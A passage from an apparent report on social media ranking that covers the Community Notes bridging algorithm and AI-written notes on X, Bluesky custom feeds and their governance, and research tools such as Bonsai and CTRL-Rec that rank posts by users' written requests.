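Both shares in the last comparison rose because Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time. The programme also admitted far more users within weeks. The researchers partly controlled for the newcomers by tracking established raters separately, but they could not run an experiment, so the evidence for conformity is only suggestive.

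Their findings complicate the conclusion of Bertani and colleagues, who also saw raters become less polarised but took it as a benefit of bridging. The data would look much the same whether raters had learned to judge notes on their merits or to predict the algorithm's verdict. The scoring of contributors can't explain most of the change that Bertani and colleagues saw, because their data ends in September 2022. But from the beginning, the bridging algorithm had discarded raters who often disagreed with its verdicts, so there may already have been some pressure to conform.

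Alimohammadi and colleagues propose judging raters by consistency instead. The software would measure how far each person's ratings differ from what the model predicts for someone with their viewpoint, and give more weight to people whose ratings differ less. This would reduce the influence of people who rate at random without reducing that of consistent dissenters. On data from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by about 6%, but nobody has yet shown that it would select better notes.

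### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, anyone with a suitable X account has been able to connect software that writes notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the programme at SpaceXAI, describe the conditions in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). A new AI writer must first pass automatic checks on 50 test notes, covering working links, abusive language and whether the notes address the post's claims without giving opinions. After that, its daily limit depends on the number of its "helpful" notes minus the number of its "not helpful" ones, divided by the total it has written. A result of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

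The programme team's own entry, the Community Writer, is by far the largest. It works in these steps:

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note or asked the chatbot Grok whether the claim is true.
2. A model predicts which posts could end up with a displayed note, and the software drops most of the others.
3. Two versions of Grok look for sources and draft notes, or decline if they see nothing to correct.
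4. Other models reject weak drafts, for example by comparing them with recent failures.
5. After submission, the software checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those displayed, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings. Daily displayed notes from all writers, human and AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. This before-and-after comparison does not isolate the effect of AI notes, but much of the growth probably added to human notes rather than replacing them. No human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts with a displayed note, and R Street found that the number of human notes held fairly steady through March 2026. Some people may still have decided not to write a note because an AI note was already there.

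R Street's study covers 31,464 notes written by 24 AI accounts over seven months. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes. For political notes, it displayed 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human notes. Each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each displayed human note. Raters praised the AI notes for directness, sourcing and neutral tone, and their most common complaint was that a note was unnecessary.

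AI writers choose their posts carefully and face limits that human writers don't, so these figures partly reflect selection. Li and Bakker (2026) compared individual ratings instead in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated AI notes more favourably than human ones, by about 10 percentage points in the centre.

AI writers cannot rate notes, so human raters still decide what appears. People's requests also direct the AI writers to posts. On 30% of the posts that ended up with a note on display, people wrote all the proposed notes. Miller and colleagues consider human writers especially useful on fast-moving or subtle topics. Raters' time is now the scarce resource. More than half of the notes without a verdict have fewer than ten ratings, and a note needs at least about ten to be displayed.

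The programme's founding principle is that users, not the platform, control which notes appear. Users still make the final decision, but more than half of the notes they approve now come from software that the platform's owner trained on their past approval. The Community Writer's code is public, and it gets no special access to the programme. But because it skips posts that are unlikely to get a displayed note, it may also skip the ones that divide people most. The strong results on political notes suggest that AI writers still cover politics, but they don't show which political posts the writers skipped.

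### Agreement and truth

The rule can display a false note if people on both sides approve it, and can hold back a true one if one side rejects it. False notes seem to be rare among those displayed, at least in medicine. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. The election reports suggest that rejected true notes are a much bigger problem. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used simulated raters and notes whose quality was known in advance, also found that the algorithm held back a substantial fraction of the helpful notes.

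Tech Policy Press' *Community Notes and its Narrow Understanding of Disinformation* questions whether a system meant to counter false information should aim for consensus at all. The think tank ISD argues in *The trust consensus paradox* that the features that earn Community Notes trust across the political spectrum also make it slow and weak on polarising topics.

Wojcik and colleagues, who designed the algorithm, warned in 2022 that it might fail on contentious political topics and, in an extreme case, work well only on trivial ones. They chose strict settings anyway because they thought displaying a bad note would do more harm than withholding a good one. They also reported that Birdwatch was producing good notes on contentious political and health topics, and promised to keep monitoring this. The later figures support both their warning and their report of good notes, since election notes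 do appear, but in the United States at less than half the usual rate.

Their argument for caution is strongest when notes are one safeguard among several. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that X originally meant the programme to complement professional fact-checkers. Meta has since replaced its fact-checking partnerships in the United States with notes, so a true correction that is too divisive to win agreement there may have no other way to reach readers. The two methods also depend on each other. In the United States, X displayed 21% of notes that cited professional fact-checks, well above the average.

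X could show more notes on divisive subjects by lowering the threshold or weakening the penalty on helpfulness. Contributors supply every rating, but the company sets the threshold and the penalty. With a threshold of 0.2, note B would appear even though all nine people who approved it were from one side and the only person from the other side did not approve it. Its score would be the same whether it was a true correction that its opponents disliked or a partisan jab, because the model uses only people's ratings and has no other information about the facts.

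## Bluesky: feeds built and maintained by users

On Bluesky, a network for short public posts much like early Twitter, anyone can write the whole formula for a feed and offer it to other users, whereas Community Notes volunteers only supply ratings for a formula that X controls. Bluesky has more than 45 million users and over 100,000 custom feeds, on subjects from gardening to medicine. Unpaid hobbyists run most of the feeds.

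### The middleware proposal

Middleware is ranking or moderation software that third parties supply and a platform's users choose. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and several colleagues set out the idea in 2020 to reduce a few companies' power over public debate. For example, a civil rights group could offer a feed that reflects its view of the news, and a newspaper could offer one that adds fact-checks. Governments would also find it harder to suppress speech by pressuring a handful of firms.

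*Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) summarises the practical doubts. Independent services would need data about users, which creates new places for it to leak. Someone would have to pay for the servers. People used to TikTok might also find independent feeds worse, or get tired of choosing between them.

Bluesky launched custom feeds in May 2023 (*Algorithmic Choice with Custom Feeds*, 2023). In *Algorithmic choice*, the company had said it wanted other people's feeds to be as easy to open as the home timeline. Zhou and colleagues consider custom feeds the first large-scale test of middleware for ranking.

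### What happens when someone opens a feed

A feed's creator publishes a short public record with the feed's name, a description and the address of the server that runs it. When a reader opens the feed:

1. Bluesky sends that server a request that identifies the reader.
2. The server returns an ordered list of post identifiers, without the posts themselves.
3. Bluesky looks up the posts, removes any that the reader's blocks or moderation settings exclude, and displays the rest.

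The creator therefore controls which posts are retrieved as well as how they are ordered. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a personalised feed of academic work, contrasts this with browser extensions that re-rank other platforms' feeds. An extension can only work with posts the platform has already picked, so it can demote bad posts more easily than it can add good ones.

Most creators host their feeds on the servers of a feed-building tool such as SkyFeed, but they can move the feeds elsewhere. *Building a Custom Bluesky Feed, Part 3*, from longform.social, describes how a triathlon feed made with SkyFeed in 2023 was later moved to a home PC by changing the server address in the feed's record. The feed kept its twenty-odd followers.

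A feed's server can read everything public on Bluesky, including posts, likes and follows. Until recently, it had no data on which posts people had opened or scrolled past. Wiggins, a programmer, trained a personal feed starting with 353 posts that had drawn a reaction. There was no record of posts seen and ignored, so the software treated another 624 posts as unwanted.

Bluesky has begun to share this data with feed developers. One creator told Zhou and colleagues that the data makes "real recommendation work" possible. A tool developer would have preferred Bluesky not to collect it, and disliked the idea of several organisations knowing what each reader does.

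### The rules of one community feed

Zhou and colleagues describe, without naming it, a community feed with more than 10,000 likes. Its rules cover four things:

- Membership: people add themselves to the feed with a hashtag.
- Keywords: a hashtag also puts a post into the feed.
- Moderation: a team of moderators looks after the feed.
- Order: the creator's own software ranks the posts and detects trending ones.

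Because people add themselves, nobody has to judge in advance who belongs, but the moderators have to deal with whoever joins. A science feed in the study instead takes posts only from a vetted list of contributors and makes moderators responsible for particular fields. An art feed promotes newcomers by accepting only artists below a certain number of followers. In another feed, any reader can add a post by replying to it with a keyword.

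The triathlon feed keeps its accounts, text patterns, exclusions and ranking weights in one settings file, and a single line in that file switches off the ranking so that the newest posts appear first. The same program could run a cycling feed with a different settings file.

Zhou and colleagues interviewed the creators of 24 feeds, 23 of which used keyword matching, sometimes with lists of approved accounts. Earlier research also found that keyword feeds dominate Bluesky. Zhou and colleagues tried to classify the rules of more than 88,000 feeds with a language model, but there was too little information about how most of the feeds work.

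Keywords are easy to start with but crude. A gardening feed that matches the word "plant" will also collect posts about power plants, and it will miss a photo of someone's first tomatoes. Spammers add the ten most popular hashtags to every post, so one creator excludes posts that combine such hashtags with sales terms. Creators can also use labelers, independent services that tag posts as spam or AI-generated, for example, and exclude posts with certain tags.

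The rules are usually regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns. Many creators find this notation hard to learn. Some admitted that they weren't sure how their own rules worked and that they changed them as little as possible.

### Providing a service or tending a community

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools, and distinguished two ways of seeing the job. Utility-providing creators want to deliver good posts to readers, who don't need to contribute anything. These creators often "set it and forget it". One runs a feed that gives people access to articles from paywalled publishers.

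Community-building creators want their readers to meet each other. They welcome new members, post in the feed themselves and talk to people who break the rules. One compared the work to being a librarian who keeps the noise down and puts the books back. The founder of GreenSky, a climate feed meant to bring scattered communities together, seems to be one of these creators. Mother Jones' *Meet the Mayor of GreenSky* calls him the feed's mayor.

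Twenty of the 24 creators were community builders, but Zhou and colleagues conclude from wider data that most creators are providing a utility. They collected 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators in January 2026. In 67.5% of the feeds, the creator had written none of the latest posts (up to 500 per feed). In 78.8%, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked or replied to any of those posts.

Many of these feeds may be abandoned. Of the 88,302, only 49,069 had at least one like, half of those had three or fewer, and 121 had more than 1,000. The data don't distinguish abandoned feeds from useful ones that need no attention. The interviews, by contrast, probably overrepresent people who care about a community, since they are more likely to answer a call for participants.

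Feeds whose creators also post in them had a median of about 12 interactions per post, compared with 1.6 for other feeds. The creator's presence may encourage people to take part, but creators may also lose interest in feeds that nobody uses.

### Unpaid work and hosting costs

Finding readers takes more work than creators expect. Seven wanted Bluesky to do more to help people discover feeds. One complained that the app's feed page still shows new users the top feeds of two years ago, all in English and often about the United States. Another had sent thousands of messages to fellow fans explaining how feeds work, and admitted this was "not a sustainable strategy".

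Creators rarely hear whether readers like their feeds, because readers have no built-in way to send a feed's creator a comment. Creators collect opinions under a pinned post, by direct message or on Discord, a chat service. The feed-building tools report figures such as how often people open a feed, but creators can't tell from these figures what to change.

Most feeds cost their creators little or nothing because the tools for building them are mostly free, which leaves the tool makers to pay for the servers. One developer hosts thousands of feeds as a hobby. About 150 sponsors used to cover most of the costs, and Bluesky once gave a $1,000 grant, but donations fell short when the network grew around the US elections. The developer also had to start storing posts for more than seven days because users demanded it, which meant worrying about backups.

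Advertising brings feed creators a little money. One of Bluesky's largest news feeds earned its creator $2,000 to $3,000 in a year, with advertisements making up about 2% of its posts. The creator donated roughly half of the money to other developers. Many of the creators interviewed did not want to profit from art or writing that other people had posted. Others thought a feed's maintainer deserved a few dollars, especially when the advertisers were independent authors and artists.

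### Tools that lower the skill needed

SkyFeed, which hosted 85% of all custom feeds in 2024, lets people build a feed without programming. Southern Fried Science, a marine science blog, used such a tool to build its own feed and published a guide for readers. Graze, another feed builder, adds a visual editor, block lists, machine-learning rankings and an advertising market. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* gives a total of 6,500 feeds.

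When custom feeds launched, Bluesky said it would make them easy to create inside the app, as Engadget's *Bluesky now lets you choose your own algorithm* reported. In September 2026, users still had to create them outside the app. Bluesky's answer is Attie, a separate app that was then in beta testing. Users describe the feed they want in ordinary language, as they can with the research tool Bonsai, and Attie also uses their past posts and likes, according to *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*.

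An assistant like this could spare creators from writing regular expressions. They would still need to check that it had interpreted their instructions correctly, so Zhou and colleagues suggest showing them examples of posts the feed would include and exclude. Welcoming members and settling arguments would take as long as before.

### MySky's control panel

MySky leaves the running of the feed to its developers and gives each reader control over the ranking. It is a project of researchers at UC Berkeley and Georgetown University, and it has more than 60,000 daily users, according to Stray (2026), in *GreenEarth is now MySky*. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show its settings panel, which follows the stages of an ordinary recommender:

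| Stage | Setting | Value in their screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Age of posts | up to 7 days |
| Sources | People the reader follows | 30% |
| Sources | Posts those people liked | 20% |
| Sources | Authors and topics the reader has liked | 25% |
| Sources | Popular posts | 25% |
| Ranking | Engaging | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Constructive | 0.50 |
| Ranking | Politics | 1.0 |
| Diversification | Repeated author | penalty |
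| Diversification | Repeated topic | penalty |

Raising the share of one source lowers the shares of the others. In the ranking, "engaging" means the usual prediction of engagement. AT Protocol's *MySky* lists the signs of a constructive post, including reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity and respect. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) explains that anger and strong disagreement can also count as constructive if they help people relate across a difference.

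Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1 and the politics setting has no effect. A sarcastic joke gets 0.8 for engaging and 0.2 for constructive, while a nurse's account of a strike gets 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the nurse's post ranks first, by 0.55 to 0.50. A reader who changes the weights to 0.75 for engaging and 0.25 for constructive sees the joke first, by 0.65 to about 0.48. A panel called "Why Am I Seeing This?" shows how each part of the process affected a post's position.

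AT Protocol calls the constructive score "bridging", but unlike Community Notes, MySky calculates it from the post itself, not from who approves of the post. The developers based the design partly on a field experiment with rankings of this kind.

Readers can change MySky's principle, but the developers chose the equal weights that everyone starts with. If readers use the controls as rarely as people do on most platforms, those weights will determine what most of them see. Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, hopes the project will also affect people who never use it, because lawmakers could require large platforms to do at least as well as a working alternative.

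Running the full system costs thousands of dollars a month because it must collect and analyse every post on the network as it appears. The developers therefore let other feed makers use their servers through a programming interface. A year's advertising income from the large news feed would pay for perhaps a month of running such a system independently.

### The most popular feed ranks by likes

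The most liked custom feed on Bluesky, For You, runs on its creator's gaming PC. For You's *Most Liked Custom Feed on Bluesky* explains that the feed finds people who liked the same posts as the reader and shows what else they have liked recently. This method, collaborative filtering, ranks posts by behaviour. The feed can probably run on a home computer because it works mainly from likes and doesn't need to analyse the content of every post.

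Zhou and colleagues take For You's success as a sign that the most popular feeds still resemble the personalised algorithms of the big platforms. For You differs from those algorithms in relying on likes, a more deliberate signal than time spent looking at a post, and in letting readers look up which of their likes led to a recommendation. But its popularity suggests that many people, when free to choose any ranking, will choose one based on what they and others have liked rather than on a written principle. Graze wants to offer this kind of personalisation to all feed creators.

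### Who decides when members disagree

The creator makes the final decisions on most feeds, though creators in the study often acted on suggestions. One who runs a feed for a medical community judged posts about Israel's bombing of hospitals medically relevant and allowed them, despite expecting complaints. Members who object can move to another feed or build their own, which is much easier than leaving a platform, but they then have to persuade the rest of the community to follow.

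Readers may not notice when a feed changes. One creator changed a joke feed overnight into one about trans rights, while dozens of people still had it pinned to their home screen. Another worried that someone could buy a popular feed and use it for propaganda. Publishing every feed's rules would make such changes easier to spot, but spammers would also learn which words to use. Zhou and colleagues instead propose showing samples of the posts that a feed promotes and suppresses.

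Blacksky has gone furthest towards collective governance. It began as a custom feed for Black users and now runs its own moderation, servers and app. *Social media's next evolution*, a New_ Public article by Blacksky's founder, Rudy Fraser, gives it two million users, but according to a reply beneath the article, this counts subscribers to its feeds and its moderation service. The number who take part in decisions must be far smaller.

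Blacksky says that volunteers from its community write its rules and that dozens of participants have managed a shared budget of $200,000. The community also holds a People's Assembly to discuss its needs. Blacksky decides on new moderation labels using Polis, a tool that lets people vote on short statements and shows where groups with different opinions agree.

The assembly asked for private posts, and the staff then had to work out how to moderate them. *Moderation on Blacksky-Only Posts*, by a team member who signs as marisa, offered the community a choice of automatic moderation, a large programme of volunteer moderators, or a mixture of the two. The team drew up these options and asked for feedback to help it decide. Blacksky also advertises tools that let other communities hold binding votes. Its published examples of shared decisions concern moderation, private posts and money, not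 how the feed orders its posts.

### Proposals for shared control of ranking

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for people to control ranking together, both of which are only proposals.

The first, communal feed curation, would let a community shape a feed around its values and publish it with a mission statement, so that outsiders could subscribe. Bluesky already provides most of the technology for this. The proposal, like most Bluesky feeds, has no procedure for members who disagree about what their values require.

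The second is a daily algorithm ballot. Each morning, users in a region would answer one question about what they wanted to see more of. The platform would then adjust everyone's feed until the next day, perhaps with 30% more local news and 20% fewer viral posts, while keeping each person's follows and interests. Cheng and colleagues expect low turnout and attempts at manipulation, and suggest a one-click ballot restricted to verified accounts.

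They don't explain how votes would become percentages. If 60% of voters choose local news, the platform could raise its share a little or a lot, and whoever sets that conversion has more influence than any voter. A ballot would at least take members little time, unlike the year of sessions at the Pittsburgh food charity.

### Would paying for ranking weight help?

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) makes a more ambitious proposal, in which communities and individuals would pay a platform to give more weight to the posts they value. These include posts accepted across a community's internal divisions and posts that represent one side of a dispute fairly alongside the other. Labels would show readers which communities agree on a post and which are arguing about it.

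Each post would get a score for each reader:

score = λ(reader) × value to reader + sum over the reader's communities of [devotion × λ(community) × value to community]

Devotion is how much the reader cares about a community, and λ is the weight that a person or community pays for. A post's value to a community depends on how much interest it attracts and how well it bridges or represents the community's divisions. The post's share of the reader's attention is its score divided by the total score of all posts.

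Suppose a reader has a devotion of 0.5 to a town and 0.5 to a gardening club, and has not paid for a personal weight. One post has a value of 0.8 to the town and none to the club, and another has a value of 0.8 to the club and none to the town. If both communities have a λ of 1, each post scores 0.4 and gets half the reader's attention. If the town council pays to raise its λ to 3, its post scores 1.2 and gets 75% of the attention. The club's post drops to 25%, although the club's valuation and the reader's devotion have not changed. The reader could restore the balance by cutting their devotion to the town to a third of its former level.

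Communities would pay for each view of the posts they support, and the money would go to the platform and the posts' writers. A community could cover its costs by accepting advertisements aimed at its members. Weyl and colleagues expect this business model to be easier to introduce on workplace networks such as LinkedIn, which already earn most of their revenue from organisations. Companies might pay for posts that help their divisions work together.

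Under Weyl and colleagues' proposal, a fan group that can barely pay for a tool to build its Bluesky hobby feed would also have to pay for attention, in competition with employers and governments. They recognise that new communities cannot pay, and want platforms to support them until they can. A platform would have a commercial reason to support groups likely to become good customers, but much less reason to support a children's illustration feed with a few hundred readers.

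The paper says that communities which curate posts would also earn revenue or ranking weight, but its detailed rules direct payments mainly to the platform and to authors. The rules include no payment for an independent developer who hosts thousands of other people's feeds, though this hosting is where Bluesky's shortage of money is worst. The platform could use its income to provide free hosting, but that would bring back some of the central control that middleware was meant to remove.

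The plan would probably not reduce the work much either. Automatic scoring could replace some keyword rules, but each community would need an administrator to set its weight, pay its bills and approve its advertisements. The platform would judge whether the administrator legitimately represented the community, and members could vote to replace them. Weyl and colleagues also suggest that communities take over moderation wherever possible, and perhaps legal liability for what their members post, but few unpaid creators would want those responsibilities.

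Weyl and colleagues call the whole design "speculative and untested". Blacksky's business model is simpler and already in use. Groups pay into their own fund, spend it on shared projects and tools, and give Blacksky a small fee for hosting and support. Their money helps maintain the community's own feeds and services but doesn't buy a higher position in anyone else's feeds.

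## Feeds that follow one user's stated wishes

Most Bluesky feeds follow rules set by one creator, and readers can choose whether to use them. Someone who wants a feed only for themselves doesn't need anyone else to agree on the rules, but still has to turn their wishes into a ranking. MySky uses sliders for this, and Attie uses a chat. Researchers have described three other methods in more detail and tested them with real users.

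| Method | What the user supplies | What the wish changes | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value weights | a slider for each of 19 human values | the order of posts the platform has already picked | 141 and 250 X users |
| Bonsai | a written description, then edits | the sources, the scores and the order | 15 Bluesky users |
| CTRL-Rec | a written request | the ordinary score, through an added term | simulations with film ratings; 19 users of the film site Letterboxd |

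Suppose Nora, who supports a charge for driving into her city's centre, asks her feed for "respectful posts that disagree with me". No keyword captures the tone she wants or her own opinions. Her past behaviour won't reveal the wish either if she usually scrolls past posts from people who disagree with her.

### A slider for each value

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) takes its 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges them in a circle with similar values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. Caring, for example, is opposite achievement.

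The language model GPT-4o reads each post, including its images and links, and gives it a mark for every value, from 0 (absent) to 6 (strong). Users set each slider between −1 and 1, and the software ranks posts by a weighted sum:

score = sum over the 19 values of (slider × mark)

Suppose Nora sets her weights to 1 for tolerance, 0.5 for respect and −1 for power. A post rated 3 for tolerance and 4 for respect scores 3 + 2 = 5. Another rated 5 for tolerance and 4 for power scores 5 − 4 = 1. Tied posts keep the platform's order.

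These settings cover only half of Nora's request. No slider represents disagreement with her, and a post praising tolerance may express exactly what she already thinks.

The marks also don't separate posts that attack a value from posts that have nothing to do with it, because both can get a 0. If someone turns tradition up, posts that mock tradition rank no lower than posts about the weather.

GPT-4o scores posts about as well as one person does. The researchers tested it on 4,562 posts, each scored by at least four people. On average, GPT-4o was 0.95 points away from the human average on a six-point scale, while an individual rater was 1.07 points away from the average of the other raters. An error of about one point is still large enough to reorder many posts.

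### Can people recognise their own values in a feed?

In March 2025, the researchers collected about 270 posts at a time from the For You feeds of 141 American X users. The participants had filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then compared two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts each, one ranked by a value they held strongly and the other in X's order. They said which feed contained more of that value. Each participant did this four times, with a different value each time.

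Participants picked the value feed in 76% of trials, against 50% for guessing. They recognised feeds ranked by caring 90% of the time and feeds ranked by independent action 62% of the time. The lowest rate was 47%, for avoiding upsetting or harming others, which the slider panel calls "respect". Only 17 people saw a feed ranked by that value, so the figure is rough, but it is a bad sign for Nora, who asked for respectful posts.

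In July 2025, another 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one, others up to five, and others all 19. People who changed one slider later recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Recognition did not fall further when people changed more than two. People with more sliders did not report significantly more work, though some with all 19 felt overwhelmed by the choice.

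The 47 people with the full panel mostly chose settings that fitted their questionnaire answers (average correlation 0.39). The resulting order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's (average rank correlation 0.06). X's order favored pleasure and novelty most, while the new feeds' largest increase was in concern for others.

The recognition test shows only that the sliders visibly change a feed in roughly the intended direction. Participants never had to choose which feed to keep reading, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues say it would take a longer study to find out which they would choose. Their software also worked only with posts that X had already picked, so turning achievement up had no effect if a user's For You feed contained no posts about it.

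### Bonsai turns a description into a feed

El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Bonsai*, built a tool that avoids this limit by choosing its own sources. It runs on Bluesky, whose open design lets outsiders supply a complete feed. Nora's request would go through four stages:

1. **Planning.** GPT-4o turns her description into suggested sources and a list of things to include or limit. It draws on a stored collection of 1,277 feeds, 300 lists and 205 starter packs, which are ready-made sets of accounts. Bonsai works from what people write, so Nora has to state her opinion before "disagree with me" can mean anything. She edits the plan to strongly prefer reasoned posts against the charge and never show insults.
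2. **Sourcing.** The software collects up to 100 posts from each source, going back 96 hours. It then looks for new ones every 30 minutes.
3. **Curating.** GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 10. Posts she strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts she prefers get 5 to 7, and posts her instructions don't cover get 3 or 4. Posts she wants less often get 1 or 2. A score of 0 removes the post.
4. **Ranking.** The software ranks the remaining posts separately by relevance, recency and popularity. It combines the three rankings with a weighted Borda count, a variant of the method that the Pittsburgh food charity's panel used. Popularity is the number of likes, plus 3 for each repost and 2 for each reply.

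Users choose the weights for the last stage from four presets, called Focused, Fresh, Balanced and Trending. To see how much this choice matters, suppose Bonsai finds four posts for Nora:

| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper describes losing customers | 9 | 10 hours | 6 |
| Economist argues against the charge | 8 | 3 hours | 43 |
| News item on the council's vote | 4 | 1 hour | 80 |
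| Jibe at people who support the charge | 0 | 2 hours | 120 |

The jibe is removed. In each of the three rankings, first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place none. If relevance carries 60% of the weight and popularity and recency carry 20% each, the shopkeeper gets 1.2 points, the economist 1.0 and the news item 0.8. Equal weights reverse the order, giving the news item 1.33, the economist 1.0 and the shopkeeper 0.67. Nora's words are the same in both cases, but equal weights put a popular and recent post that she never asked for first.

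### What 15 people did with it

El Malki and colleagues gave Bonsai to 15 Bluesky users in the summer of 2025, for a median of 11 days, and interviewed them before and after. The participants built 36 feeds and specified much more than topics. Fifteen feeds had instructions to leave something out, such as "outrage-farming content", and 12 had criteria for quality or engagement. One participant had muted 30 words on Bluesky to escape politics, but it hadn't worked. With Bonsai, they could read colleagues' posts about research without their posts about politics.

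Seven people checked a sample of 420 posts from 14 of the feeds against the instructions. They judged 70% relevant and 16% irrelevant, and said that Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. That 7% may be too much for a user who wants less abuse.

Four of the 15 participants put in extra work and found it worthwhile. Five were content with their first feed after minimal edits. The other six didn't get what they wanted at first, and either gave up or started a new feed. One had asked for more local people and for accounts followed by the people they already followed. Bonsai had no data on either but built a feed anyway, without explaining the problem.

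Several participants enjoyed being able to like a post without changing their future feed. On other platforms, a like or a reply also affects what the algorithm shows them later, whether or not they intend it to.

Some wishes were uncomfortable to write down. One participant wanted fewer posts about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to say so when people living through the conflict couldn't look away. Survey answers can mislead because people claim admirable wishes they don't act on. People can also leave wishes they're ashamed of out of a written request, though an engagement feed would have picked those up from their scrolling.

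A study this small can uncover problems and show the range of things people ask for, but not how common either is. Four of the 15 participants found the extra work worthwhile, which even in a random sample would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 8% to 55%. This sample was far from random, since all but one were academics and all were already active on Bluesky. The study also had no control group, so it doesn't show whether Bonsai satisfied people more than another new feed would have.

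### CTRL-Rec adds a term to the score

Bonsai is expensive to run because a large language model reads every candidate post. El Malki and colleagues don't expect a big platform to run it in this form and suggest leaving most of the work to cheaper models. Carroll, Foote and colleagues had already worked out a way to do this in *CTRL-Rec* (2025). Carroll and coauthor Milli also worked on the Twitter audit that compared engagement with stated preferences.

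CTRL-Rec keeps the weighted sum that most platforms use and adds the request to it:

score = [w₁f₁(u, i) + w₂f₂(u, i) + …] + w_control × v(u, i, r)

Here u is the user, i is the item and r is the request. The part in brackets is the ordinary score, which is mostly predicted engagement such as likes and replies. The new term, v, estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item, given the request. The weight w_control sets how much the request counts relative to the ordinary score.

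The simplest way to get v would be to ask a language model about every item. For the roughly 87,000 films in the MovieLens collection, a public set of film ratings, that would mean 87,000 questions for each new request. A social network might need billions. Carroll and colleagues instead use distillation, in which a small, fast model learns to imitate a large, slow one:

1. A language model looks at real users' film ratings and invents requests they might make. These range from passing moods to permanent rules and wishes for self-improvement.
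2. A second language model scores how well randomly chosen films fit the requests. This produced 220,000 training examples.
3. The researchers train two embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers. One produces a list for the user and request together, f(u, r), and the other a list for each item, g(i). Training adjusts both until multiplying the two lists gives roughly the score that the language model gave.

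v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The platform can compute an embedding (a list of numbers) for every item in advance. When a request arrives, it only has to embed the request and then do a great many multiplications, which take little computing power. Collaborative filtering multiplies lists of numbers for users and films in the same way.

The calculation takes little compute, so a platform can apply the request to all its posts during retrieval. This matters for Nora because, if she has rarely reacted to opponents of the charge, their posts may never reach the small pool that a re-ranking tool works with.

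### Nora's request in numbers

Suppose each list has just two numbers, one for respectfulness and one for opposition to the charge. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers have no such labels.) Nora's request becomes 0.6 and 0.4. The shopkeeper's post has 0.9 for both, so its fit with the request is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.90.

| Post | Ordinary score | Respectful | Against the charge | Fit with request | Total if w_control = 0.5 | Total if w_control = 2 |
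|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| Polite supporter | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 1.66 |
| Jibe | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 1.54 |

The jibe comes first and the post Nora wanted comes last at the lower weight, and the order reverses at the higher one. The shopkeeper's post takes first place once w_control passes about 1.04. Platforms usually set such weights by experiment, though Carroll and colleagues note that a platform could let users set this one. Bonsai removes the jibe however popular it is, while CTRL-Rec can only rank it lower.

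CTRL-Rec has an advantage in interpreting the words "with me" because its estimate depends on the user as well as the request. It could in principle infer Nora's opinions from her history instead of asking for them, but nobody has tested this with political posts. The method also scores each item separately, so it can't yet handle requests about the feed as a whole, such as "make half of it local news".

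### Tests with film lovers

Carroll and colleagues chose films because few other fields have large, recent public datasets linked to people's behaviour. In a simulation, they tried to turn one MovieLens user's top ten recommendations into another's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap. Adding written requests cut the remaining gap by about 30% for pairs of users with similar tastes and up to about 45% for pairs with very different tastes. But a language model wrote the requests with access to the target list, and it could revise them based on the results. A person with only a vague idea of what to watch would probably do worse.

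The researchers then recruited 19 Letterboxd users. Each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight minutes with the filters and CTRL-Rec. The order varied so that practice didn't favour either version.

| Measure | Filters only | Filters and CTRL-Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of expressing preferences (out of 7) | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Sense of control (out of 7) | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction with recommendations (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
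| Effort (out of 7) | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |

Four of the six differences were statistically significant, but those in effort and in films marked "Interested" could easily be due to chance. Participants liked being able to describe a mood or name films they had enjoyed, and one asked for something to watch with his partner.

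Because everyone tried both versions, 19 people are enough to detect an effect as large as the three-point gain in ease of expression. But they are too few to support the paper's conclusion that CTRL-Rec doesn't reduce engagement, because a sample this size could easily miss a small loss. Clicking "Interested" during a short test is also weak evidence of whether someone will come back next month.

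The system was also compared with genre and decade filters, which are crude and therefore easy to beat. The researchers recruited participants through social media, university channels and personal connections, and Letterboxd attracts people who enjoy thinking about films. They also set w_control to 0.995. Since they describe the combination as an interpolation between two rankings, the request probably had nearly all the weight. The result therefore provides little evidence about the even balance a commercial platform might choose.

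### What people can ask of Meta

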